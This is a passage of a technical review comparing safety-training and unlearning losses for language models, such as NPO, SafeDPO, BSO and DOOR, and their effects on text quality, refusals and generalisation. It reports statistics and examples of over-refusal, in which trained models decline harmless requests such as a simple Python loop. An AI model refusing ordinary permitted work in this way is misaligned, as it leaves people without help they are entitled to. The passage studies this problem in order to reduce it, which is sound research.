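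Under gradient ascent, utility quickly fell to zero and the model wrote gibberish. Forget quality rose briefly, then fell too. When the task was to forget only two authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth update, after about five passes over the 40 answers. Adding a retain loss did not prevent the collapse. Stopping early could, but the best stopping point varied between tasks without a clear pattern.

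| Share of authors to forget | Gradient ascent, with or without a retain loss | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Peaks at the sixth update, then collapses | Near-perfect forget quality |
| 5% | Never reaches 0.05 | Exceeds 0.05 |
| 10% | Never reaches 0.05 | Exceeds 0.05 and keeps most utility with a retain loss |
| 20% and 30% | Never reaches 0.05 | Exceeds 0.05 with a retain loss |
| 50% | Never reaches 0.05 | About 0.001 with a retain loss of weight 1, above 0.05 with weight 5 |
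| 90% | – | Exceeds 0.05 with a retain loss of weight 12 |

With a retain loss, NPO produced the kind of output unlearning aims for. The model answered questions about the authors it was trained to forget with wrong facts in well-formed sentences, and it still answered other questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues trained DPO with "I don't know" as the chosen response, and it failed differently, because the model began to give similar replies to common-knowledge questions.

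The retain loss also improved forgetting. In the 10% task, forget quality rose as the loss's weight increased from 0 to 2, then fell at 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts. In the 50% and 90% tasks, the tuned weights kept utility above 0.55.

### Damage from NPO itself

Later results are less favourable to NPO. When Zhou and colleagues used it without a retain loss to make a model forget 5% of the fictitious authors in TOFU, model utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. Utility still fell by 74% when they applied NPO only to the words that carried the unwanted facts.

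Such a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model failed at everything, because utility is a harmonic mean, which a single very low value can pull down. If eight of the nine measures were 0.7 and the ninth 0.01, utility would be only 0.08. But Zhou and colleagues also found that the model's predictions had moved far from the original ones on text it was supposed to retain.

The damage was more complete on MUSE, a benchmark in which a model has to forget news articles or the Harry Potter books. The table shows how closely a Llama-2-7B model's answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

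| Training | News to forget | News to retain | Books to forget | Books to retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 54.6 | 45.9 | 69.4 |
| Trained without the forgotten text | 31.7 | 55.3 | 30.1 | 69.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 21.2 | 5.9 | 0 | 3.7 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 45.0 | 42.4 | 0 | 10.6 |

Without a retain loss, NPO did as badly as gradient ascent. NPO's slower divergence therefore delays the model's breakdown but may not prevent it. Adding a retain loss recovered most of the lost knowledge on the news task but little on the books task. On the news task, the model with the retain loss also remembered too much of the articles it was meant to forget.

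Zhou and colleagues attribute the severe degeneration on MUSE to the large amount of text to forget. This matters for safety training because a dataset may contain thousands of harmful responses, compared with only 400 answers in TOFU's 10% task. But safety training could stop earlier, since it does not have to imitate a model that never saw the harmful text. Neither benchmark contains harmful instructions, so the results indicate which losses are fragile but not how many harmful responses a model can unlearn safely.

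### SafeDPO's margin

Kim and colleagues found that SafeDPO's answers became less helpful at Δ = 50, and they recommend values from 0 to 10. They argue that a large Δ keeps the update close to full strength, and they call the result an unlikelihood-style update. That name is misleading, because the original unlikelihood training almost stops lowering a token's probability once that probability is small, whereas this update keeps its full weight and is therefore gradient ascent on the harmful response.

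The explanation also leaves out half of the update, which raises the probability of the safe response with the same weight. This does not necessarily protect the model's text. Gradient ascent with an equally weighted retain loss also raises the probability of one text while lowering that of another, and it collapsed on TOFU. Equal weights in the loss can produce very unequal changes in the model, because the upward push on a text weakens as the model learns it. With a step size of 1 on the logits, raising a token whose probability is already 0.9 adds only 0.1 to its logit, while lowering a token with a probability of 0.01 subtracts 0.99.

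The size of Δ matters only if training runs long enough. With β = 0.1, the updates for Δ = 20 and Δ = 50 are almost identical until a pair's margin reaches about 150. If the text degenerates at Δ = 50 but not at Δ = 20, the cause must be pairs that training pushed past that margin. If the safe response's probability hasn't changed, a margin of 150 means that the tokens in a 200-token harmful response have become, on average, less than half as likely.

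Helpfulness can also fall because a model refuses more often, so the result at Δ = 50 does not by itself prove that the text broke down. Clearer evidence of damage comes from a setting Kim and colleagues recommend. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight models with SafeDPO's published defaults, which include Δ = 10. The table compares five of them before and after SafeDPO. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard have an AI judge score answers from 1 to 5, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The last column averages results on four benchmarks of malicious requests.

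| Model | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard | MMLU | Unsafe answers after SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.37 to 2.13 | 3.74 to 1.55 | 64.3% to 33.2% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-12B | 4.38 to 2.80 | 3.35 to 1.84 | 58.4% to 50.1% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.40 to 3.13 | 4.14 to 2.50 | 57.6% to 47.5% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.15 to 2.56 | 3.21 to 1.92 | 31.2% to 31.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 4.31 to 4.03 | 4.04 to 1.67 | 69.9% to 69.2% | 6.7% |

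Gemma-2's helpfulness score on AlpacaEval fell below 2.81, its score before any instruction training. Kim and colleagues report no such damage at Δ = 10. A reward model rated their trained models as more helpful than the reference model, although human raters found fewer of SafeDPO's answers helpful.

The learning rate is a likely reason. Cherednichenko and Klypa's peak rate was 200 times Kim and colleagues' rate of 10⁻⁶, although the effective difference is smaller because adapters usually need higher rates than full models do. Cherednichenko and Klypa also trained for one pass instead of three. Still, a range of 0 to 10 for Δ is a useful guide only if the learning rate is close to Kim and colleagues' rate.

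### BSO's penalty and amplification

*BSO* reports a more detailed sweep, but only on one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The sweep varies the penalty C, which replaces SafeDPO's Δ, and λ, which sets how strongly the loss amplifies pairs far from their target.

With λ fixed at 0.2, the paper tests eight values of C from 5 to 50. Small values left the answers helpful but made them only slightly safer. A value of 30 gave the best balance between helpfulness and safety. From 40 upward, the model became less helpful without becoming any safer.

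With C fixed at 30, results were best at λ = 0.2 and declined gradually at 0.3 and 0.5. Helpfulness and the harmless ratio both collapsed at 0.6 and fell even further at 1.0.

The paper attributes the collapse to too much weight on pairs of one safe and one harmful response. This explanation is probably incomplete. According to the formula for the weight, C = 40 with λ = 0.2 and C = 30 with λ = 0.6 give such a pair the same initial weight, about 2 × 10²⁰. But the model collapsed only with the second setting, although the first also made it worse.

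The two settings treat a pair differently once it has passed its target, which is a scaled margin of C for a mixed pair and 0 for a pair of safe responses. The table shows the pair's weight at that stage, before multiplication by β.

| Scaled margin beyond the target | Logistic loss, as in SafeDPO | BSO, λ = 0.2 | BSO, λ = 0.6 | BSO, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.68 | 5.0 | 37 |
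| 10 | 0.00005 | 1.8 | 101 | about 5,500 |

Under the logistic loss, the weight disappears once the model has learned a pair, but under BSO's default loss it eventually grows again for any λ above zero. Gradient ascent pushes at a constant rate, but with λ = 1 BSO pushes exponentially harder the further a pair moves beyond its target, and the loss has no lower bound. A larger C postpones this growth for mixed pairs, while a larger λ speeds it up. That could explain why raising λ did more damage than raising C.

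Gradient clipping limits the size of each step, so training does not follow these weights exactly. The paper also reports that a very large C causes numerical instability, which may have contributed to the damage. Checking the margins during the failed runs would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Weak regularization in DPO

Even without a safety margin, DPO can severely degrade a model if β is small enough. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO at different values of β, quality fell severely at β = 0.01. They note that Yixin Liu and two co-authors found a similar pattern in 2024, with DPO working best near 0.1 and getting worse at about 0.01 and at 1 or above.

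Dividing β by ten means a pair needs ten times the margin to reduce the sigmoid factor by the same amount. It also makes each gradient ten times smaller at the start, but an optimizer such as AdamW largely cancels that reduction. The model therefore keeps taking steps of about the usual size for much longer.

Suan, the method Cherednichenko and Klypa developed, worked well at every β they tried. But β in Suan sets only the strength of the anchoring term, so this result doesn't show that Suan is robust to the same change. The part of the loss that compares the two responses doesn't contain β, so its pressure on the model still weakens once the chosen response is clearly more likely than the rejected one.

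Because of these differences, the same number can correspond to strong pressure in one loss and weak pressure in another. DPO and SafeDPO can be compared by the pairwise margin at which the sigmoid factor falls to 0.1.

| Loss | β | Δ | Margin at which the factor is 0.1 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | – | 22 | Moderate loss of helpfulness in most of Cherednichenko and Klypa's models |
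| SafeDPO | 0.1 | 10 | 122 | Rated helpful by a reward model in Kim and colleagues' runs, often damaged in Cherednichenko and Klypa's |
| DPO | 0.01 | – | 220 | Collapse of Llama-3.1 |
| SafeDPO | 0.1 | 20 | 222 | High harmless ratio in Kim and colleagues' runs |
| SafeDPO | 0.1 | 50 | 522 | Less helpful answers in Kim and colleagues' runs |

Even on this scale, there is no single threshold. DPO with β = 0.01 and SafeDPO with Δ = 20 relax at almost the same margin, but Kim and colleagues report damage only at Δ = 50. SafeDPO with β = 0.01 would relax even later, at a margin of about 1,220, yet Cherednichenko and Klypa mark only DPO as collapsed at that β. BSO's C cannot be placed on this scale, because the weight never falls that low with the loss used in BSO's main experiments. C is equivalent to Δ only under the logistic loss.

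Each threshold also comes from a single model with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Applying any of them to a much larger model or to other data without a new sweep would be risky.

### When nonsense counts as safe

Cherednichenko and Klypa warn that their collapsed DPO model's safety can't be judged from its rate of unsafe answers. The same problem affects any measure that counts harmful outputs. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to malicious requests are unsafe. If training turns nine out of ten answers into nonsense, and the judge marks all the nonsense as safe, the unsafe share falls to 4%, even though 40% of the readable answers are still unsafe.

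The effect can occur without any safety training. Before instruction training, Gemma-2 gave unsafe answers to 25.6% of the requests in MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful prompts. After training on ordinary instructions, it gave unsafe answers to 51.1%. The model had presumably become better at answering all requests, including harmful ones.

In the SafeDPO results above, Mistral and Gemma-2 gave the fewest unsafe answers, but both had lost much of their quality. Qwen-3 kept nearly all of its AlpacaEval score and gave the most unsafe answers. Mistral and Gemma-2 may therefore appear safe partly because they are unable to answer. Cherednichenko and Klypa shade the safety scores of badly damaged models in grey for this reason.

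However, cost models don't always score degenerate text as harmless. In BSO's failed runs, the harmless ratio collapsed along with helpfulness. Cost models are trained on readable answers, so their scores for broken text may be unpredictable. A low harmless ratio therefore doesn't rule out degeneration either.

Safety scores need to be read alongside a measure of text quality, but some quality measures don't detect degraded text. DeepSeek's MMLU score did not fall after SafeDPO, although its written answers became much worse. Qwen-3's AlpacaEval and MMLU scores changed little, but its ArenaHard score fell by more than half. ArenaHard has harder prompts and allowed answers of up to 4,096 tokens, compared with 512 on AlpacaEval, so it may reveal failures that don't appear in short answers.

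Broken text can score well on a measure of variety. On NoveltyBench, which tests whether a model can give several different good answers to a prompt, Gemma-2 scored 9.86 out of 10 for distinctness after SafeDPO, but 1.12 out of 5 for usefulness. With Suan, it scored 8.26 for distinctness and 4.57 for usefulness.

Harmless prompts show more clearly than dangerous ones whether a model can still write well. Kim and colleagues asked five people to rate answers to 100 questions from PKU-SafeRLHF and to ignore safety when judging helpfulness. The raters found 86.8% of the reference model's answers helpful, but only 49.9% of SafeDPO's. Many of the questions were dangerous, so this drop includes refusals that the developers wanted.

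The judge should also be independent of the training. When Kim and colleagues measured helpfulness with a reward model nearly identical to the one used to train SafeRLHF, SafeRLHF scored 10 out of 10 and SafeDPO scored 1.3. A different reward model rated the two about equally.

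## Do these objectives make models refuse harmless requests?

Models trained with SafeDPO often refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. In two studies, they refused 12% and about 18% of the harmless prompts from XSTest. But plain DPO on safety data can cause even more of these refusals, and so can supervised fine-tuning on refusals, whose loss does not penalize harmful responses. Over-refusal therefore depends at least as much on the training data as on how strongly the loss suppresses harmful responses.

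### How researchers test for over-refusal

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines over-refusal as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible. Its examples include a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and one from a shopkeeper who wants to know popular shoplifting methods to watch for them. The shopkeeper's question is harder to judge because the answer would also help a shoplifter.

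XSTest has ten types of harmless prompts, along with unsafe prompts that serve as contrasts. OR-Bench is much larger, with about 81,000 prompts from an automated pipeline, and includes a hard subset of about 1,300.

Some refusals are difficult to recognise, and a judge that looks only for apologies would miss them. When Cherednichenko and Klypa asked for the steps to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes, their DPO model refused on the grounds that this was illegal. Their SafeDPO model's answer was instead that a harmless virus was impossible as a teaching tool. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), who introduced XSTest, saw something similar in one configuration of Llama 2, whose responses described questions such as how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful".

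### SafeDPO's results on XSTest

Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to judge the answers and counted partial and full refusals together. The table shows their percentages as counts. P-SACPO is a variant of SACPO.

| Method | Harmless prompts refused, of 250 | Over-refusal | Harmful answers to 200 unsafe prompts | Harmless ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, more helpful response chosen | 0 | 0% | 171 | 14.5% |
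| The same, without pairs whose chosen response is harmful | 1 | 0.4% | 147 | 26.5% |
| DPO, safer response chosen | 10 | 4% | 37 | 81.5% |
| SafeRLHF | 8 | 3.2% | 31 | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 6 | 2.4% | 28 | 86% |
| P-SACPO | 3 | 1.2% | 31 | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 31 | 12.4% | 0 | 100% |

SafeDPO refused 23 more harmless prompts than SafeRLHF and gave 31 fewer harmful answers. The difference in refusals is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001, 95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 percentage points). The other four safety-trained models refused between 3 and 10 prompts, and those differences could be noise.

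This calculation treats the prompts as independent, but a model that misreads one of the ten prompt types could refuse many similar prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger. Each row also comes from one trained model and one judge. XSTest's prompts are meant to be easy to misread, so the SafeDPO model would probably refuse far fewer than 12.4% of everyday requests.

The models also differ in safety, so their refusal rates are hard to compare. A fairer test would tune every method to the same harmless ratio and then count the refusals.

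### Does a hard constraint cause over-refusal?

Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to SafeDPO's hard constraint, which gives harmful responses zero probability at the optimum. They argue that this can make a model cautious about harmless prompts that share words with harmful ones. Methods that limit only the average harmfulness of responses leave some probability on risky ones, so models trained with them can be less cautious.

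This explanation does not follow from SafeDPO's optimum. The constraint bans only harmful responses, and advice on playing *Call of Duty* is harmless. If every plausible answer to a prompt is safe, SafeDPO has the same optimum as DPO, which favours the more helpful answer. Suppose the reference model refuses such a prompt 3% of the time, and a helpful answer has a reward 1 point higher than a refusal. With β = 0.1, the optimal model would refuse about once in 700,000 responses. The over-refusal must therefore come from how a model trained on limited data falls short of this optimum.

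The training data are one possible cause of unnecessary refusals. Most PKU-SafeRLHF prompts invite harmful responses, and the safe response is often a refusal or a change of subject. When asked for the best scams, for example, the SafeDPO model advised against them and suggested starting a business or freelancing. Such data give a model few examples of answers to harmless questions that contain alarming words.

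However, all the methods in the table used the same dataset, so the prompts alone cannot explain why SafeDPO refused the most. DPO trained to prefer the safer response used the same mixed pairs, in the same order, and refused only 10 harmless prompts. SafeRLHF may have been partly protected from refusing harmless prompts because its settings include a weight for a "ptx" loss, which usually means that ordinary training text is mixed into reinforcement learning.

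Röttger and colleagues suggest that over-refusal comes from lexical overfitting, in which a model becomes too sensitive to particular words and phrases. Training on dangerous prompts would then also make the model refuse harmless prompts with similar wording. SafeDPO's margin could increase this effect because it keeps training the model against harmful responses for longer.

A small spill-over from dangerous prompts to look-alikes would be enough to produce a gap not far from the one in the table. Suppose a model initially refuses 3% of look-alike prompts, and every increase of 100 in the pairwise margin on dangerous prompts raises the log-odds of refusing a look-alike by 1 (an invented rate). The model would refuse 3.7% of the look-alikes at a margin of 22, where DPO's sigmoid factor has dropped to 0.1, and 9.5% at a margin of 122, the corresponding point for SafeDPO with Δ = 10.

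Testing a model trained using SafeDPO with Δ = 0 on XSTest would separate the effect of reordering the pairs from the effect of the margin. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Cherednichenko and Klypa report this test.

### Over-refusal in eight models

Cherednichenko and Klypa compared DPO, IPO, SafeDPO and their own method, Suan, which updates the model less on pairs it already ranks correctly. They used 100 of XSTest's harmless prompts and 1,320 from OR-Bench's hard subset. Each cell gives the over-refusal rate on XSTest, then on OR-Bench, in percent.

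| Model | Before preference training | DPO | IPO | SafeDPO | Suan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 2.7 / 1.8 | 37.4 / 45.4 | 9.8 / 5.6 | 16.1 / 26.7 | 7.3 / 3.7 |
| Falcon3-7B | 3.6 / 1.5 | 22.4 / 29.1 | 6.2 / 2.9 | 15.6 / 10.9 | 7.4 / 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0 / 1.9 | 20.2 / 29.9 | 4.2 / 2.5 | 20.1 / 21.9 | 6.2 / 3.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.0 / 2.0 | 13.6 / 11.1 | 5.9 / 3.0 | 18.4 / 18.9 | 5.2 / 3.3 |
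| Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 / 1.7 | 23.2 / 34.6 | 4.7 / 4.4 | 16.0 / 19.4 | 8.0 / 5.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3.3 / 1.6 | 28.5 / 33.8 | 7.8 / 3.8 | 17.2 / 22.3 | 6.8 / 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.2 / 2.1 | 31.2 / 38.2 | 8.9 / 4.9 | 18.9 / 24.1 | 8.5 / 4.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 5.8 / 2.4 | 25.8 / 31.5 | 9.2 / 5.2 | 19.5 / 20.8 | 9.7 / 4.8 |
| Average | 4.2 / 1.9 | 25.3 / 31.7 | 7.1 / 4.0 | 17.7 / 20.6 | 7.4 / 4.0 |

DPO made models refuse more harmless requests than SafeDPO did, except in Gemma-2, although the two were nearly tied on XSTest for Llama. DPO's loss has no safety margin and its derivation has no hard constraint, so over-refusal can occur without either. SafeDPO models also gave fewer unsafe answers to malicious requests, so their lower refusal rate did not come from weaker suppression of harmful responses.

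SafeDPO damaged several of these models, which could lower their measured refusal rates because a judge might not count a garbled answer as a refusal. But Falcon3 and Qwen-3 refused less after SafeDPO even though they kept AlpacaEval scores of about 4 out of 5 under both methods.

A difference in the training pairs is a more likely reason. Cherednichenko and Klypa's DPO pairs apparently each matched a safe response with an unsafe one. SafeDPO also keeps pairs of two safe responses, with the more helpful one labeled as chosen. If the DPO data contained no such pairs, only SafeDPO trained its model to prefer more helpful responses.

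Kim and colleagues found the opposite, with fewer refusals under DPO than under SafeDPO when the safer response was always chosen. They used a different reference model, learning rate and set of DPO pairs, so the two studies together do not establish how the margin affects refusals.

Over-refusal did not rise in step with suppression. Suan and IPO had nearly the same over-refusal rates, but Suan's models gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers to malicious requests. Suan used the same safety dataset as the other methods, so a gentler loss can limit over-refusal without additional harmless prompts. Cherednichenko and Klypa used XSTest to help choose Suan's τ but ran the other methods with published defaults. This gave Suan only a small advantage, since its over-refusal on Llama ranged from 7.0% to 9.1% across the values they tried.

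### Why low helpfulness ratings do not prove over-refusal

The people who rated helpfulness for Kim and colleagues also judged safety. Each model gave two answers to each of the 100 questions.

| Model | Rated safe | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 43.0% | 86.8% |
| SafeRLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% |
| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% |

The fall in helpfulness is weaker evidence of over-refusal than it seems, because many of the questions were dangerous and the raters counted harmful instructions as helpful. A model that stops answering such questions will therefore score lower on helpfulness. SafeDPO reduced the share of unsafe answers by 51 percentage points and the share of helpful answers by 37, so refusals of dangerous requests could account for the whole drop in helpfulness.

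The totals also limit how many answers could have been both safe and helpful. For SafeDPO, at least 44.2% were both, because 94.3% and 49.9% add up to 144.2%. For the reference model, at most 43% were both, because only 43% were rated safe. Answers that were both safe and helpful therefore did not become rarer in this sample.

These ratings also did not reflect how often the models refused harmless prompts on XSTest. Human raters found SafeRLHF and SafeDPO almost equally helpful, although SafeDPO refused nearly four times as many of those prompts. GPT-5.1 even preferred SafeDPO's answer in about 60% of the comparisons in which both answers were safe. On dangerous questions, such comparisons mostly measure how constructively a model declines.

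### Adding harmless prompts to the training data

A model can learn to over-refuse without any loss term that suppresses harmful responses. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared safety methods on four models that write out their reasoning before answering. One method, DirectRefusal, uses supervised fine-tuning to teach refusals. It raised over-refusal on the XSTest benchmark from about 1% or less to between 32% and 50%. The same models still gave harmful answers to between 24% and 52% of the dangerous prompts in the HarmBench benchmark.

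ThinkSafe and DirectRefusal are both supervised methods, but they train on different responses. On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe refused 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts and answered 9.1% of HarmBench's prompts harmfully, compared with 37.6% and 24.4% for DirectRefusal. The choice of training responses can therefore matter a great deal, even when the objective has no term that lowers the probability of harmful ones.

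Mixing ordinary requests into the safety training data is one way to preserve helpfulness. In *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B on safety data, general helpfulness data, or both. They measured helpfulness by the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and safety by the share of harmless answers to prompts that invite harmful text.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless answers |
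|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 10.99% | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34% | 96.9% |
| DPO, both | 14.71% | 39.7% |
| IPO, both | 13.15% | 89.8% |
| BFPO, both | 13.33% | 95.2% |

After DPO on safety data alone, the model responded to a simple request for a Python loop by confirming that Python has loops, but gave no code. Adding the helpfulness data to DPO fixed the low win rate but undid most of the safety training.

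BFPO, proposed by Zhang, Torr and colleagues, avoided most of this trade-off. Its squared loss resembles IPO's, but the target margin depends on the safety labels. BFPO sets the largest positive target when the more helpful response is safe and the other is harmful. If the more helpful response is harmful, the target is negative, so training favours the other response. Each batch also contains equal amounts of safety and helpfulness data.

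This evidence is indirect, because AlpacaEval does not measure refusals and ordinary instructions rarely contain alarming words. Training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones should address lexical overfitting more directly, because the model would see the word "kill" both in requests it should answer and in requests it should decline. OR-Bench's automated pipeline could supply many such prompts, although a developer who trained on them would need a different benchmark for testing. Zhang, Torr and colleagues did not train on such prompts, so the benefit remains a prediction.

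### Holding the model in place on harmless prompts

Reinforcement learning provides direct evidence for a remedy. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built Beacon, a method based on GRPO that treats harmful and harmless prompts differently in two ways.

The first change is to the reward. A reward model scores each answer for safety (r_s), usefulness (r_u) and honesty (r_o), and for correctly formatted answers the reward is

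$$
R(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_s & \text{if the prompt is harmful} \\ \min\!\big(r_s,\ \tfrac{1}{3}(r_s + r_u + r_o)\big) & \text{if the prompt is harmless} \end{cases}
$$

Suppose a refusal of a harmless request scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.5 for honesty, while a good answer scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. A reward based on safety alone would be the same for both, but Beacon's reward is 0.5 for the refusal and 0.83 for the good answer.

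The second change is an additional KL penalty, on harmless prompts only, that keeps the model close to its state before safety training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed each change in turn when training Qwen3-8B.

| Protection for harmless prompts | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| KL penalty only | 7.8% |
| Separate reward only | 6.6% |
| Both | 1.2% |

Each change roughly halved over-refusal, and together they nearly eliminated it. All four versions also included supervised training on safe responses to harmful prompts. Without that training or either change, over-refusal was 10.2%, so the safe examples seem to have added about 4 percentage points.

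The full method also gave harmful answers to far fewer of HarmBench's prompts than plain GRPO did (4.0% versus 27.7%). The effect of each protection on safety by itself is harder to tell, because the averages in this experiment are inconsistent. For the version with 14.4% over-refusal, the paper reports an average of 2.36%, but that over-refusal alone would add 3.6 points to the four-benchmark average used elsewhere in the paper.

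On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, plain GRPO raised over-refusal from 0.4% to 25.6%, while Beacon kept it at 0.4%. Beacon also had a better average safety score than GRPO, although it gave slightly more harmful answers on HarmBench. DPO also caused little over-refusal in this study (2.0% on Qwen3-8B), but it barely made the model safer.

Restricting the KL penalty to harmless prompts preserves useful behaviour without also preserving harmful answers. A larger β in DPO or a stronger anchoring term in Suan cannot do this, because both also apply to dangerous prompts. A developer could add the same penalty to SafeDPO by supplying a separate set of harmless prompts. If it worked as well there as it did with GRPO, SafeDPO could keep a large safety margin without making the model refuse so many harmless requests.

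## Do harmful responses that were not in the training data also become less likely?

Training a model against as few as 100 harmful responses can make it much less likely to answer dangerous questions it has never seen. In the most direct test, attempts to get such answers succeeded about 80% of the time without safety training and less than 8% of the time with it. The losses do not guarantee this, because they are computed on the specific responses in the training data. In some experiments, those responses became unlikely but the model gave the same information in other words.

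### One recorded response among many

Suppose a model answers a dangerous question harmfully 40% of the time, and the recorded harmful response accounts for 1% of that probability, or 0.4% of all answers. Training lowers the recorded response's probability to zero, and that probability is spread over the other answers in proportion to their own. The model still answers harmfully 39.8% of the time, because other responses made up 99% of the harmful probability. A specific response of 100 tokens usually has a share far below 1%.

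*Harmful mass* here means the total probability of all harmful answers to a prompt. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) gives a similar argument for single words. If the unwanted word has a probability of 0.6 and a synonym has 0.3, removing the unwanted word raises the synonym's probability to 0.3/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

Training can affect an unrecorded response only through the parameters that it shares with the recorded ones. If s_u is the gradient of an unrecorded response's log-probability, the earlier rate equations extend to

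$$
\text{unrecorded} = d_w\,(s_w \cdot s_u) - d_l\,(s_l \cdot s_u)
$$

Suppose all gradients have norm 1, and the unrecorded response's gradient, s_u, has a cosine of 0.6 with the recorded harmful response's gradient and 0.2 with the safe one's. With both weights at 1, the unrecorded response falls at a rate of 0.4. Doubling the push-down weight raises the rate to 1.0. Overlapping gradients can make the chosen response less likely, but they also spread the penalty to harmful responses that are not in the training data.

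### Paraphrases that survive

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* that NPO often suppresses a text without suppressing its meaning. They trained Llama 3.2 1B to forget a tenth of the fictitious authors in TOFU. The original model answered that one author typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the probability score of that sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model answered, "She mainly writes in English."

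They also took a range of answers from the original model and sorted them by likelihood. The most likely answers were closest in meaning to the forgotten text, and NPO made them more likely. Ren and Sutherland, by contrast, found that DPO made paraphrases of the rejected response less likely. Both results fit the squeezing effect if the paraphrases that gained probability are the ones the model was already likely to write.

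To address this, Li and colleagues sample the model's own confident answers and suppress those too. When Llama 3.1 8B had to forget 5% of the authors, their method scored 0.60 on a combined measure of forgetting and general ability, compared with 0.53 for NPO. With 10% of the authors, the gain was only 0.01. In safety training, a developer would first have to check which samples are harmful, because the model's most confident answer may be a refusal.

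### From theft to bomb-making

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence that suppression generalises. They split 200 HarmBench questions into 100 for training and 100 for testing. Each training question had a harmful response from an uncensored model and a refusal from GPT-4o. Their method, Safe Unlearning, combines NPO on the harmful responses with supervised training on the refusals and 1,000 ordinary conversations.

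The success rates in the table are averages over five kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability per token, so a perplexity of 2 means an average probability of about one half. Each cell gives the result for Mistral-7B, then Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Jailbreak success, training questions | Jailbreak success, unseen questions | Perplexity of harmful responses to unseen questions | Over-refusal on XSTest |
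|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 84% / 73% | 84% / 80% | 1.8 / 1.7 | 2.8% / 4.0% |
| Supervised refusals | 66% / 73% | 68% / 71% | 2.0 / 1.7 | 5.6% / 4.4% |
| DPO, larger β | 16% / 27% | 19% / 32% | 40 / 2.2 | 17.6% / 8.8% |
| DPO, smaller β | 4% / 2% | 5% / 3% | 17 million / 860,000 | 24.4% / 35.6% |
| Safe Unlearning | 4% / 4% | 7% / 4% | 760,000 / 590,000 | 7.2% / 29.6% |

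Supervised refusal training and Safe Unlearning use the same data, but only Safe Unlearning penalises the harmful responses. Comparing them nearly isolates the effect of that penalty, although the weights on the loss terms they share may differ. The effect is large, and almost as large on unseen questions as on the training questions.

Refusal training still determines what replaces the harmful answers. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed it from Safe Unlearning, both models answered harmful questions with repetitive nonsense.

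Harmful responses that were not in the training data also become less likely, reportedly because harmful responses resemble one another. They form a cluster in the model's internal representations and share many phrases. In a harmful response to an unseen question, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004. The probability of the opening word "Here" fell to almost zero before a harmful plan, but remained at 0.93 in an answer about Japanese business etiquette.

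The perplexity results may overstate the generalisation, because the same uncensored model generated the harmful responses for both training and testing. Part of the increase in perplexity could reflect that model's style. The jailbreak results do not have this problem, because they use the trained models' own answers.

Suppression worked less well where harmful answers have little in common. Instructions for building a bomb tend to share the same steps, but articles that deny a historical atrocity can use many different arguments. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also saw failures with subtle discrimination and with requests whose harmfulness depends on context.

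### Why DPO may be a poor fit for learning to refuse

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* argues from DPO's gradient that DPO teaches refusals poorly. The gradient shrinks as the pairwise margin grows. With β = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, a margin of 10 makes the sigmoid factor that scales the gradient only 0.007. DPO then almost stops increasing the refusal's probability, even if the refusal is still unlikely because most of the margin came from lowering the harmful response's probability.

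The paper's other objection is that DPO's update has no term that directly lowers the probability of responses outside the training pair. It can raise their probability if their gradients point in a similar direction to the update.

### DOOR and W-DOOR

The paper's alternative, dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR), gives each response its own term:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,\, y_{l,<k}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}
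$$

DOOR's supervised term trains the model to refuse even after the first few tokens of a harmful answer, y_{l,<k}, where k varies at random. Its other term, NPO, lowers the probability of the harmful answer. Ignoring the added tokens, the weight on raising the refusal's probability is always 1, while the weight on lowering the harmful answer's probability starts at 1 and shrinks as the log-ratio falls. At a log-ratio of −10, that second weight is 0.013, so DOOR is nearly ordinary refusal training.

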